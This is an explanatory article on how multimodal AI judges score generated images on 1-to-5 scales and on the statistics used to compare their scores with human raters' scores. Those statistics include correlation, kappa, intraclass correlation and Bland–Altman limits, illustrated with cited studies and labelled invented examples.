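# How well multimodal AI judges agree with human raters, and why their scores on 1-to-5 scales can run high

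## How a multimodal model rates content on a 1-to-5 scale

A multimodal judge is an AI model that grades images, video, audio or documents in place of a person. It is usually a general-purpose language model that accepts pictures or sound as well as text, such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, and it follows written instructions. The grade is often a whole number from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). AI researchers call any short ordered scale like this a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, whose own scales measured agreement with statements. To test whether a judge can replace people, researchers have a panel of human raters grade the same items and compare the judge's scores with the panel's averages.

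### One image, one rating

*ImagenWorld* (Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 image generators on 3,600 tasks, using scores from both people and an AI judge. Its guide for raters includes the prompt "Slide about diabetes symptoms" and gives "#di%et@es" as an example of garbled lettering. Suppose a generator produces a tidy slide that lists most of the symptoms but has "#di%et@es" as its title. A rater has to decide how good that image is.

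The answer depends on the rubric, a written description of what each score means. Sani and colleagues wrote one for each of four criteria. Two of them run roughly like this:

| Score | Prompt relevance | Artifacts (flaws left by the generator) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relation to the prompt | Severe flaws that ruin the image |
| 2 | Mostly wrong, with a vague connection | Major flaws, easy to see |
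| 3 | Key ideas present, with errors or omissions | Minor flaws; the image remains usable |
| 4 | Mostly accurate, with minor issues | Very subtle flaws, if any |
| 5 | Complete, clear and fully on topic | No visible flaws |

The slide earns a 3 or a 4 for relevance, depending on how much weight the rater gives the missing symptoms. A careful rater could defend an artifacts score of either 2, by treating the title as a major flaw, or 3, by judging the slide still usable.

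The judge in *ImagenWorld* was Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, which followed a procedure that *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had introduced for generated images. The model receives the image, the prompt and the scoring instructions, then writes an answer. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) prints a typical set of instructions for grading an AI assistant's reply to a question about a picture. They describe each score up to 5, list the factors to weigh, and tell the model to act as an unbiased judge, give its reasoning first, and end with a line in the form "Score: X". For the diabetes slide, the output might be two sentences noting the missing symptoms and the unreadable title, followed by "Score: 3". A short program then finds that line and stores the number.

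A judge can also give a score without writing a number. In *VQAScore*, Lin (2024) asks the model a yes-or-no question about whether an image shows a given thing, and uses the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the score, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Lin objects to written scores because judges often give similar ones, such as 90 out of 100, to most images whether or not they match the prompt.

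Three people also rate the same slide independently. Sani and colleagues recruited 22 raters, mostly graduate students, who spent 30 to 90 seconds on each image. Raters who gave less than 5 had to tick a flaw from a list or describe one, so 5 was the quickest score to give. If the three relevance scores are 3, 4 and 4, the panel mean is 3.67, and the judge's score of 3 is 0.67 points lower. One such difference means little, but differences over thousands of images show how the judge's scores depart from people's.

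### What the criteria cover

Prompt relevance is whether the image shows what the prompt asked for. A well-drawn diagram of the food chain fails if the prompt was "Explain the water cycle". Aesthetic quality covers layout, colour and legibility. Content coherence, another criterion in *ImagenWorld*, is whether the parts of an image make sense together. For example, a chart titled "growth over time" should not show falling values. Artifacts are technical faults such as extra limbs, warped edges and nonsense lettering, and a high artifact score means the image has few of them.

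Other kinds of content need different criteria. *UVE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes 15 aspects of generated video, including flicker and the naturalness of motion. *ChartAnno* (2026) covers the notes and highlights that models add to charts. People and the judge score these annotations from 0 to 5 on the same five criteria, including how well an annotation guides the reader's attention.

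Someone then has to decide how the criteria combine. *COMFYCLAW* (2026) gave its human raters a single 1-to-5 scale for prompt alignment, aesthetics and image quality together. A 2 on that scale means notable misalignment or notable quality problems, so a beautiful picture of the wrong thing and an ugly picture of the right thing can get the same score. Ku and colleagues keep the criteria apart and let the weakest one dominate. Their judge gives several sub-scores from 0 to 10 for semantic consistency (does the image match the prompt and any reference pictures?) and several for perceptual quality (does it look natural and free of artifacts?). The overall score is

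O = √(lowest consistency sub-score × lowest quality sub-score).

In one of the paper's examples, an image is supposed to show a particular dog in a particular car. The judge gives 7 for following the prompt, 9 for the likeness of the dog, 0 for the likeness of the car, 7 for naturalness and 8 for absence of artifacts. The overall score is √(0 × 7) = 0, whereas a plain average of the five scores would be 6.2.

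People and judges can also apply the same criterion differently. Another illustration by Ku and colleagues shows a cat beside a pot that was supposed to match a reference photograph. The person and the judge nearly agree on semantic consistency, with 10 and 9. On perceptual quality, the person gives 5 because the pot looks different from the one in the photograph, while the judge gives 8, citing the shadows and lighting. The three-point difference comes from the set-up, because in this procedure the judge rates perceptual quality from the generated image alone and can't compare the pot with the reference. One could also argue that the person counted the flaw under the wrong criterion.

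### Where the method came from

Before AI judges, researchers scored images automatically with fixed formulas. The best known, CLIPScore, turns an image and its prompt into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Lin points out that it handles word order poorly and can confuse "The moon is over the cow" with "The cow is over the moon". *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey, adds that such formulas cannot reliably check an edit like turning two balloons into three. Language models offered an alternative, first for judging text. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used two tests of chatbots, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, to show that strong models such as GPT-4 approximated people's choices between two answers, as *Jury Duty* (2026) recounts.

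*VIEScore* applied the idea to generated images in December 2023. The paper defines the judge as a function that returns a rationale and then a score. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so the rationale can affect the score only if it comes first. However, the answer template printed in the paper lists the score first, so a model that followed it would have scored the image before giving its reasoning. In the revised 2024 version, the best judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reached a correlation of 0.40 with human raters, compared with 0.46 among the raters themselves. A correlation of 1 means the same order of images, and 0 means no relation. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

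By 2026 model judges had become the normal way to score an image benchmark. Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues (2026), in *VIF-Bench*, list eight benchmarks for images made from reference pictures or visual instructions, including their own. All but the oldest, DreamBooth from 2022, use a judge such as GPT or Gemini. They use judges because they consider large-scale human evaluation prohibitively expensive. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, reports that most recent benchmarks use judges, though it still recommends human evaluation for calibration. Research on text is moving the same way. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, studied papers from computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. Among those on long generated texts, the share with human evaluation fell while the share with model judges appeared to rise.

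### Scoring one item or comparing several

Grading one item at a time, as with the diabetes slide, is called pointwise scoring. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two items, and in ranking, it puts several in order. Chen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark MLLM-as-a-Judge tested models in all three formats. *VisionQ* (2026) shows several outputs of computer vision methods and asks which is best on one named criterion. Its human raters were warned not to pick whatever looked most attractive overall. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaces the scale with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which five people also answered.

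People differ in how strict they are, so one rater's 3 may be another's 4, yet both may agree on which of two videos is better. Wang and colleagues therefore collected their human labels as comparisons.

As generators are added, however, the number of pairwise comparisons grows faster than the number of images to score. Oshima and colleagues ran eight generators on 1,241 tasks, which produced 9,928 images to score. Comparing every pair of generators on every task would have taken 34,748 comparisons. A ninth generator would add 1,241 images to score, while pairwise comparison would require 9,928 more comparisons.

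Developers also want absolute scores for what they can do with them. A team can set this month's average beside last spring's without bringing back the old images. A company can decide to publish only images that score 4 or more, and a laboratory can throw out training images below 3. A comparison cannot support a pass mark by itself, because it yields a winner even when both images are bad. (Wang and colleagues allow for this by adding "same good" and "same bad" to the possible answers.)

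Scores are comparable only if a 4 means the same thing for every system. *GMO-E$^2$DIT* (2026), on the editing of shopping images, therefore uses the same judge, prompt and parsing rules throughout, and sets the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. Changing the judge can change the scores considerably. Oshima and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score the same images out of 10, and their average scores ranked the eight generators in the same order. But for scene coherence, GPT-5 gave the generator FLUX.1 Kontext an average of 4.45, while Gemini gave it 6.06. Either judge would do for choosing the best generator overall, but with a pass mark of 5 for coherence, FLUX.1 Kontext would fail under GPT-5 and pass under Gemini.

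### What an average assumes

A 1-to-5 score is ordinal, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3 but the steps between scores aren't necessarily equal. In the artifact rubric above, going from 2 to 3 turns a picture with major flaws into a usable one, while going from 4 to 5 only removes subtle flaws that the picture may not have had. In the instructions printed in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, the description of a 5 also adds creativity and granularity, which are absent from the description of a 4.

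Averaging treats the steps between scores as equal, even if they aren't. Sani and colleagues average the scores of three raters and rescale them to run from 0 to 1, which changes the units but keeps the assumption. This assumption can determine which image ranks higher. Suppose one image receives 2, 5 and 5, and another receives 3, 4 and 4. Their means are 4.0 and 3.67, so the first image ranks higher. But if the step from 2 to 3 is three times as large as each of the other steps, the five points on the scale become 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. The means are then 5.33 and 5.67, and the second image ranks higher.

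If one system has at least as large a share of 5s as its rival, of scores of 4 or more, and so on down the scale, its average will be at least as high, however the points on the scale are spaced. Published averages rarely come with enough detail to check this.

### People average 3.5 and the judge averages 3.9

Suppose now that a panel and a judge have scored the same images, and that the panel averages 3.5 while the judge averages 3.9. What has gone wrong, and does it matter? Here are five images with invented scores and three judges that all fit the description. (The judges' decimals could come from averaging repeated ratings.)

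| Image | Panel mean | Shifted judge | Squeezed judge | Disordered judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The shifted judge scores every image 0.4 points above the panel, so subtracting 0.4 recovers the panel's scores exactly. After the same subtraction, the squeezed judge's score is still too high for image 1 and too low for image 5, although it ranks all five images in the right order. No uniform correction of the scale will fix the disordered judge's scores, because it gives higher scores to the images that people liked least.

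The shifted and squeezed judges can both identify the best image without correction, but they pass too many images if the pass mark is 3.8. At that mark, the panel passes images 4 and 5. The shifted judge also passes image 3, the squeezed judge passes every image except image 1, and the disordered judge passes only the three images that the panel fails. The panel's average is 3.5 and the judge's is 3.9 in all three cases, so only an image-by-image comparison of the scores shows which kind of judge is in use.

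## Measures of agreement: correlation, absolute difference and signed gap

Researchers usually summarize how well a judge agrees with a human panel using one or two of about a dozen measures. The same judge can look excellent on one measure and useless on another, because each one omits some information. Invented scores for ten images are enough to show this.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
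|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Judge A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Judge B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Judge C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3.0 |

Judge A's scores are shifted, judge B's are squeezed and judge C's are disordered, as in the earlier example, but here only A's average is above the panel's. Judge C gives each score exactly as often as the panel does, but often to the wrong image. For example, it gives a 3 both to image 1, one of the two images the panel rated lowest, and to image 10, one of the two the panel rated highest. Here is how the three judges do on every measure in this section.

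| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Exact agreement | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
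| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Bland–Altman limits | −0.03 to 1.63 | −1.31 to 1.31 | −2.26 to 2.26 |

### Level and distance

The signed gap is the judge's average minus the panel's. If J is the judge's score for an image, P is the panel's, n is the number of images and Σ means the sum over all of them, then

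signed gap = Σ(J − P) / n.

A positive gap means leniency and a negative one means severity. Judges B and C both have a gap of 0, although B is wrong about four images and C about six, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The same thing happens with real judges. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini graded 45 written solutions to German law problems on a 100-point scale. Its average grade was 0.01 points below the human graders' average, but its grade for a typical solution was 10.8 points away from theirs.

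That second figure is the mean absolute error (MAE), which drops the sign of each difference before averaging:

MAE = Σ|J − P| / n.

The MAE shows how far off a single score is likely to be, but not in which direction. Judges A and C look equally good by this measure because both have an MAE of 0.8. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025) had OpenAI's o1 regrade answers from the Brazilian bar exam, in which each candidate writes one essay and four shorter answers. The MAE per answer was 0.28 points on a civil law exam and 0.24 on a labour law exam. On the civil law exam, every error favoured the candidate, so o1's total was 7.50, compared with the examiners' 6.10. On the labour law exam, the errors cancelled out and both totals were 8.15. The pass mark is 6, so the civil law candidate had already passed, but the same overshoot would also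 pass a candidate whom the examiners had given 4.6.

Exact agreement is the share of images for which J equals P, and within-one agreement is the share for which they differ by at most one point. Both are easy to explain, but within-one agreement is also very easy to achieve on a five-point scale. A judge that gave all ten images a 3 would be within one point of the panel on six of them. If people had given only 4s and 5s, a judge that always answered 4 would reach 100%. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a judge of text came within one point of the mean of 16 experts in most cases. That result is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because both the judge and the experts gave near-ceiling scores on at least one of the dimensions.

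Exact agreement is also hard to measure against the average of several raters. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metric Match* that this average need not be a whole number, whereas the judges they study always give one. No judge's score can exactly match a panel mean of 3.67, so researchers have to round the mean or compare the judge with one rater at a time, and either choice changes the agreement percentage.

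### Order

Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the panel's. The most common version, Pearson's r, is

r = Σ(J − J̄)(P − P̄) / √(Σ(J − J̄)² × Σ(P − P̄)²),

where J̄ and P̄ are the two averages. The formula subtracts each side's own average and divides by each side's own spread. Adding a point to all of a judge's scores therefore leaves r unchanged, and so does squeezing them evenly toward the middle. Judge A has an r of 0.97, which falls short of 1 only because the scale stops at 5. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, warns of exactly this: two raters can correlate perfectly while one is always higher. The verbal labels that people attach to correlations don't help. By the scale in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), where 0.80 and above is "very strong" and 0.60 to 0.79 is "strong", all three judges would come out well, including the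 one that can't tell image 1 from image 10. (That paper uses correlation only as a first filter and then applies a test based on kappa, described below.)

Like an average, Pearson's r treats the steps between scores as equal. Spearman's correlation avoids this by replacing the scores with ranks, giving tied images the average of the ranks they share, and then applying the same formula. Kendall's correlation counts pairs of images instead. If C is the number of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the panel and D is the number that it puts in the opposite order, then

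τ = (C − D) / √(pairs the judge does not tie × pairs the panel does not tie).

This version is called tau-b. The panel distinguishes 40 of the 45 pairs. Judge C orders 29 of them correctly, reverses 6 and ties 5, so τ is 23/40, or 0.58. Judges A and B never reverse a pair, so only ties lower their scores. Judge A ties four pairs that the panel distinguished, and judge B ties eight.

Both rank correlations use only the order of the scores, so they don't measure how high the scores are or how much better one image is than another. A judge that scored the ten images 3.1, 3.1, 3.2, 3.2 and so on up to 3.5 would get a perfect 1 on both.

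### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who scored images at random would still agree now and then. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe).

Here po is the observed share of exact agreement, and pe is the share expected if the judge and the panel each gave every score as often as they do now but assigned the scores to images at random. The ten-image panel uses each score 20% of the time, so pe is 0.20 for any judge. Judge A agrees exactly with the panel on 20% of the images, so its kappa is 0, the value for random guessing, even though it never puts two images in the wrong order. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses the term "kappa deflation" for the difference between exact agreement and kappa, which here is 0.20 for judge A, 0.10 for B and 0.15 for C.

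Kappa can also fall to near zero when nearly all the items are in one category. Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, had two people mark AI models' answers to Japanese school exams as right or wrong. On ten mathematics answers by GPT-5, the two agreed 70% of the time, but their kappa was 0.00. The published figures are possible only if one marker accepted all ten answers and the other accepted seven. Chance agreement is then also 70%, and kappa is 0 because it measures only agreement above chance. A marker who gives every item the same mark gets a kappa of 0 even if most of those marks are right.

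On a 1-to-5 scale, ordinary kappa has the further drawback that a miss by one point costs as much as a miss by four. Weighted kappa fixes this by giving each disagreement a size:

κw = 1 − (average disagreement observed / average disagreement expected by chance).

Linear weights measure the size of a disagreement as |J − P|, and quadratic weights measure it as (J − P)². With linear weights, judges A and C tie at 0.50, just as they tie on MAE. With quadratic weights, A leads by 0.80 to 0.70 because C has two two-point errors, each of which counts four times as much as a one-point error. A published weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the weights.

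Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as kappa, α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. To estimate chance disagreement, kappa uses separate score distributions for the judge and the panel, while alpha pools all the scores and calculates how much two scores drawn from that pool would differ on average. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing scores, which is why James recommends it for studies where not everyone rates everything.

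Anyone using alpha must choose a distance between scores, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) chooses it to suit the type of rating in each benchmark. For unordered categories, any two different labels are equally far apart. For scores with equal steps, the distance is the squared difference, as in the table above. The ordinal distance adds half of the ratings at each of the two scores to all the ratings between them, then squares the total. If hardly anyone gives a 1 or a 2, the distance between those two scores is tiny, and alpha barely drops when a judge confuses them. That may be reasonable for a general summary, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to catch the few terrible images.

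### Consistency and absolute agreement

The intraclass correlation (ICC) asks what share of all the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the images, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. It comes in two main versions. For one judge and one panel, with σJ and σP for the standard deviations of their scores (the usual measure of spread), they are

consistency = 2rσJσP / (σJ² + σP²)

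absolute agreement ≈ 2rσJσP / (σJ² + σP² + gap²).

The second formula leaves out a small correction that disappears as the number of images grows. The consistency version does not depend on the gap, so judge A's value stays at 0.95. The absolute-agreement version includes the gap in its denominator, which lowers A's value to 0.82. Both versions penalise a difference in spread, so neither matches Pearson's r for judge B, whose r is 0.95 but whose consistency is 0.86.

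Comparing the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the ICC is a simple test for leniency or severity. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise researchers to compute the different versions side by side. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, one rater scores systematically higher than the other, and if the values are nearly equal, there is little systematic difference. Readers can't make this check when a paper reports only "ICC = 0.95". They also need to know whether the figure describes a single rater or the average of several, since averages are more reliable.

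The formula for absolute agreement, without any correction, is also the formula for quadratic weighted kappa and for the concordance correlation coefficient, which James describes as a stricter alternative to Pearson's r. Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances gives a similar value. In the table, quadratic kappa, alpha and absolute agreement never differ by more than 0.03, so reporting all three adds little to reporting one. This may help to explain a result in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which compared human and model ratings of summaries and of generated images. Pearson's r, kappa and alpha showed broadly similar patterns and gave little insight into where the disagreement came from. Each measure combines several of a judge's faults into one number or leaves some of them out.

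### Limits of agreement

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two instruments, and they mostly use a method that the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland introduced in 1983. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found it in 85% of such studies. The method keeps the signed gap and adds a range:

limits of agreement = signed gap ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences J − P.

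If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall inside the limits. Judge A's limits run from −0.03 to 1.63, so it almost never scores below the panel. Judge C's run from −2.26 to 2.26, so it can score more than two points above or below the panel on a 1-to-5 scale. The limits distinguish these two judges, which MAE does not, but they do not show whether a judge is good enough. The review *Medical Diagnostic Tests* stresses that users have to decide in advance how much error they can accept.

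The calculation assumes that the gap and the spread of the differences are the same for bad images as for good ones. To check this, researchers plot each difference J − P against the average of J and P. Judge B fails the check because its differences fall from +1 for the worst images to −1 for the best, even though they average 0. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* includes a plot of this kind from slightly altered radiology data, in which one rater overestimates low values and underestimates high ones. The Spearman correlation for the same data is 0.94, and the ordinary scatter plot doesn't show the problem.

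The plot can slope even when the judge is not at fault, however. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* explains that a trend appears whenever the two sets of scores have different variances. The covariance between J − P and the average of J and P is (σJ² − σP²)/2, so the slope is downward whenever the panel's scores are more spread out than the judge's. The judge may be using a narrower range of the scale, but chance also adds spread to the scores of a panel of only two or three people, and that alone can make the plot slope.

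### Splitting the error into three parts

Squared differences have a convenient property that absolute differences lack: their average splits exactly into a part for the gap, a part for the difference in spread and a part for imperfect correlation. The derivation takes three lines. For any set of differences, the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

mean squared error = gap² + variance of (J − P).

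The variance of a difference is

σJ² + σP² − 2rσJσP.

Adding and subtracting 2σJσP turns this into (σJ − σP)² + 2σJσP(1 − r), and so

mean squared error = gap² + (σJ − σP)² + 2σJσP(1 − r).

The standard deviations here are population values, calculated with n rather than n − 1 in the denominator. They are 1.41 for the panel, 1.17 for judge A, 0.89 for judge B and 1.41 for judge C.

| | Gap | Spread | Correlation | Mean squared error |
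|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Judge B | 0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Judge C | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The totals match a direct calculation. For example, Judge C has two errors of two points and four of one point, so its mean squared error is (2 × 4 + 4 × 1)/10 = 1.2.

Four-fifths of judge A's error comes from the signed gap, and subtracting 0.8 from all its scores would reduce the mean squared error from 0.80 to 0.16. All of judge C's error comes from the correlation part. Two-thirds of judge B's error comes from the narrow spread of its scores. Stretching them would help, but it couldn't separate the images that people scored 1 from those they scored 2, because B gives both a 2.

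For a given r, the mean squared error is smallest when σJ equals r × σP, so matching the panel's spread does not minimise a judge's error unless r is 1. If judge C pulled all its scores 30% of the way toward 3, its error would fall from 1.20 to 1.02, although its ranking of the images would be just as bad as before. A judge with a low r can therefore lower its squared error by keeping its scores near the middle of the scale. Anyone who selects or trains judges on squared error alone will tend to favour judges that do this.

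### When all the images are about equally good

Suppose a laboratory keeps only the four best of the ten images, which the panel scored 4, 4, 5 and 5. Judge A gives all four a 5, and judge B gives all four a 4. Their correlations, which were 0.97 and 0.95, are now undefined, because identical scores have no spread and the formula divides by zero. Judge C's correlation falls from 0.70 to −0.30. The judges have not changed, and the MAE of both A and B on these four images is only 0.5.

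Nagl and colleagues could report an MAE but no correlation for some of their grading criteria, because the judge gave all 15 AI-written solutions the same score on those criteria.

The milder case is more common and easier to miss. Suppose that the judge's score is the panel's score plus a random error with standard deviation e. Then

r = σP / √(σP² + e²).

With e equal to 1 and the panel's spread at 1.41, as in the ten images, r is 0.82. If the images are more alike and the panel's spread is only 0.5, r is 0.45. The mean squared error is 1 in both cases. Kappa, alpha and the ICC also fall, because they too measure disagreement relative to the variation in the sample. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

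Takami and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marking with human marking across 11 models, using the share of open-ended answers that each marker accepted. The correlation was 0.90 in science, 0.60 in mathematics and about 0 in Japanese. The Japanese result is probably due partly to the human marks, which varied little because people accepted close to 25% of the answers from almost every model. The Japanese exam also had only four open-ended questions, and GPT-4o rejected every answer from several models. Still, the near-zero correlation is poor evidence that GPT-4o is worse at marking Japanese.

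A high correlation between two instruments may also show only that the researchers chose a very varied sample, as Bland and Altman argued. *A Nondestructive Indirect Approach to Long-Term Wood Moisture Monitoring* repeats this point before comparing two ways of measuring moisture in wood. Almost any judge will correlate well with human raters on a test set that mixes realistic images from the best current generator with blurry ones from a 2021 model. As generators improve and more images earn a 4 or a 5, correlations with human raters will tend to fall even if the judges stay just as accurate. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the standard deviation of the human panel's scores, which many papers omit.

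### Single items and averages per system

Many published correlations are between averages. Researchers average the judge's scores for each generator, do the same with the panel's scores, and correlate the two sets of averages. This correlation is usually higher than the one across individual images, sometimes much higher.

Correlation is higher over generator averages than over single images because averaging reduces noise. If the generators' true quality has a variance of 0.25, and the judge and the panel each add an independent error with a variance of 1 to every score, the correlation over single images is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.20. Averaging 12 images per generator divides the error variance by 12, which raises the correlation to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75, although the judge is no more reliable on any one image.

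Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reports both kinds of correlation for the same data. The study used text, so its figures are not direct evidence about images, but the arithmetic is the same. It collected 2,500 answers from 25 chatbots to test whether the models' descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour. To measure the behaviour, three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the answers for five traits on a 1-to-5 scale, but no judge rated models from its own company. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers on the same scale, with about three ratings per answer.

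Across those 300 single answers, the correlation between people's and judges' scores ranged from 0.14 for deference (how far a model follows the user's lead and withholds its own judgment) to 0.60 for guardedness (how cautious it is). For the averages of the 25 models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.78, with the same two traits at the ends. The judges are therefore fairly reliable for identifying the most cautious chatbots, but almost no help in deciding whether a particular answer is deferential.

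Contreras chose the 300 answers partly by the judges' own scores, so that low, middling and high scores would all appear. This widened the range and, as the paper acknowledges, probably raised the correlations. The study also covered only 25 models. When Contreras used the judges' scores for all 2,500 answers, the correlation for guardedness was 0.63, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.84. Image benchmarks often compare even fewer systems. *ImagenWorld* had 14, for instance, and a correlation over 14 averages can change a lot when one generator is added or removed.

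Averaging also removes only errors that vary from answer to answer. The judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' average word counts, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. If a judge treats long answers as verbose and people often don't, it will make the same kind of error on every answer from a wordy model, and averaging over more answers won't remove it. Averaging doesn't remove a uniform gap either, so Judge A would still be 0.8 points too high after ten thousand images with the same mix of scores.

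### Which measure for which use

Someone who wants to rank generators needs the order of their averages, so the judge should be assessed with Spearman's or Kendall's correlation over systems. A gap between judge and human scores doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for every system. But if the judge overrates one generator by 0.8 points and another by 0.2, it will reverse their order whenever the second is actually better by less than 0.6 points. It's therefore worth reporting the gap for each system separately, since few summary statistics give the same information. Choosing the best of four images made from one prompt requires a correlation within prompts, because a judge may rank the generators correctly overall and still pick the wrong image.

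Someone who wants to report an average score ("our images average 3.9") needs the signed gap, because a correlation of 0.97 can occur with any gap the scale allows. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for attractiveness ratings: consistency is enough to pick the highest-rated faces, but researchers who use the absolute ratings need absolute agreement. The gap should be reported with its uncertainty. Judge C's gap of 0 is based on only ten images and has a margin of about 0.8 points either way, so the judge could easily be lenient. If individual scores matter as well as the average, the MAE or the limits of agreement should also be reported.

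When scores are used with a pass mark, the pass-or-fail decisions need to be compared directly. With a pass mark of 4, judge B makes the same decisions as the panel, judge A passes two images that the panel failed, and judge C wrongly passes one image and wrongly fails another. With a pass mark of 5, all three judges agree with the panel on eight of the ten images, but they make different errors. A wrongly passes two images, B wrongly fails two because it passes none, and C makes one error of each kind. Their kappas at this mark are 0.55, 0 and 0.38 respectively. Nagl and colleagues reported a kappa of this kind, 0.60, alongside their correlation of 0.76, because a high correlation does not guarantee agreement at the threshold.

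Even kappa gives false passes and false rejections equal weight, although users seldom consider them equally serious. A company that publishes images automatically may care mostly about false passes, while a laboratory with too little training data may care more about the good images it discards. For these users, the counts of each error at the cutoff score they intend to use are more informative than any coefficient.

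## The human panel as the standard, and how far people agree with each other

All the measures of agreement count any difference between the judge's score and the panel's as the judge's error. But panels make mistakes too, and people can disagree without anyone being wrong. To tell whether a difference is the judge's error, one needs to know what the panel mean represents and how much it would change with other raters.

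### Truth and taste

For a criterion such as spelling, the panel mean estimates a fact. A slide titled "#di%et@es" has a spelling mistake whether or not anyone notices it. If two of three raters miss the mistake, the panel mean is too high, and a judge that spots it is right to score lower. Extra raters help because they can notice mistakes that others miss.

Beauty is different, because only people's reactions could prove a panel wrong. The panel's mean estimates the average taste of the population that the raters come from. Graphic designers might give the slide 2.5 and nurses 4.0, and both averages could be accurate. The average may also match nobody's rating. A mean of 3 can come from ten people who all chose 3, or from five who chose 1 and five who chose 5. Many criteria mix fact and taste. Whether a hand has a sixth finger is a matter of fact, but people can reasonably disagree about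 how badly the extra finger spoils the picture.

People sometimes agree more about facts than about taste. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, assembled ten datasets in which several people had labelled the same items. The average correlation between two raters was 0.77 for the features of skin lesions in photographs and 0.41 for the quality of written prompts.

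*Video-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for generated video, found the opposite. Krippendorff's alpha among its raters was 0.63 for image quality and 0.55 for aesthetics, but 0.42 for whether the scene matched the prompt and 0.37 for whether the action did. The paper attributes this to some raters giving high scores to attractive videos that don't follow the prompt. The three-point scales used for scene and action may also have contributed. The judge's averages for the seven generators on these scales ran from 2.25 to 2.93, so there was probably little variation for raters to agree about. Low agreement alone doesn't show that a criterion is a matter of taste.

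### How reliable an average is

Suppose each rating is the sum of two parts: a score that reflects what raters in general think of the image, and a personal deviation that differs from rater to rater. The reliability of a single rating, r, is the share of the variance that comes from the common part. Averaging k raters leaves the common part alone and divides the variance of the personal part by k, so the reliability of the average is

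R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910.

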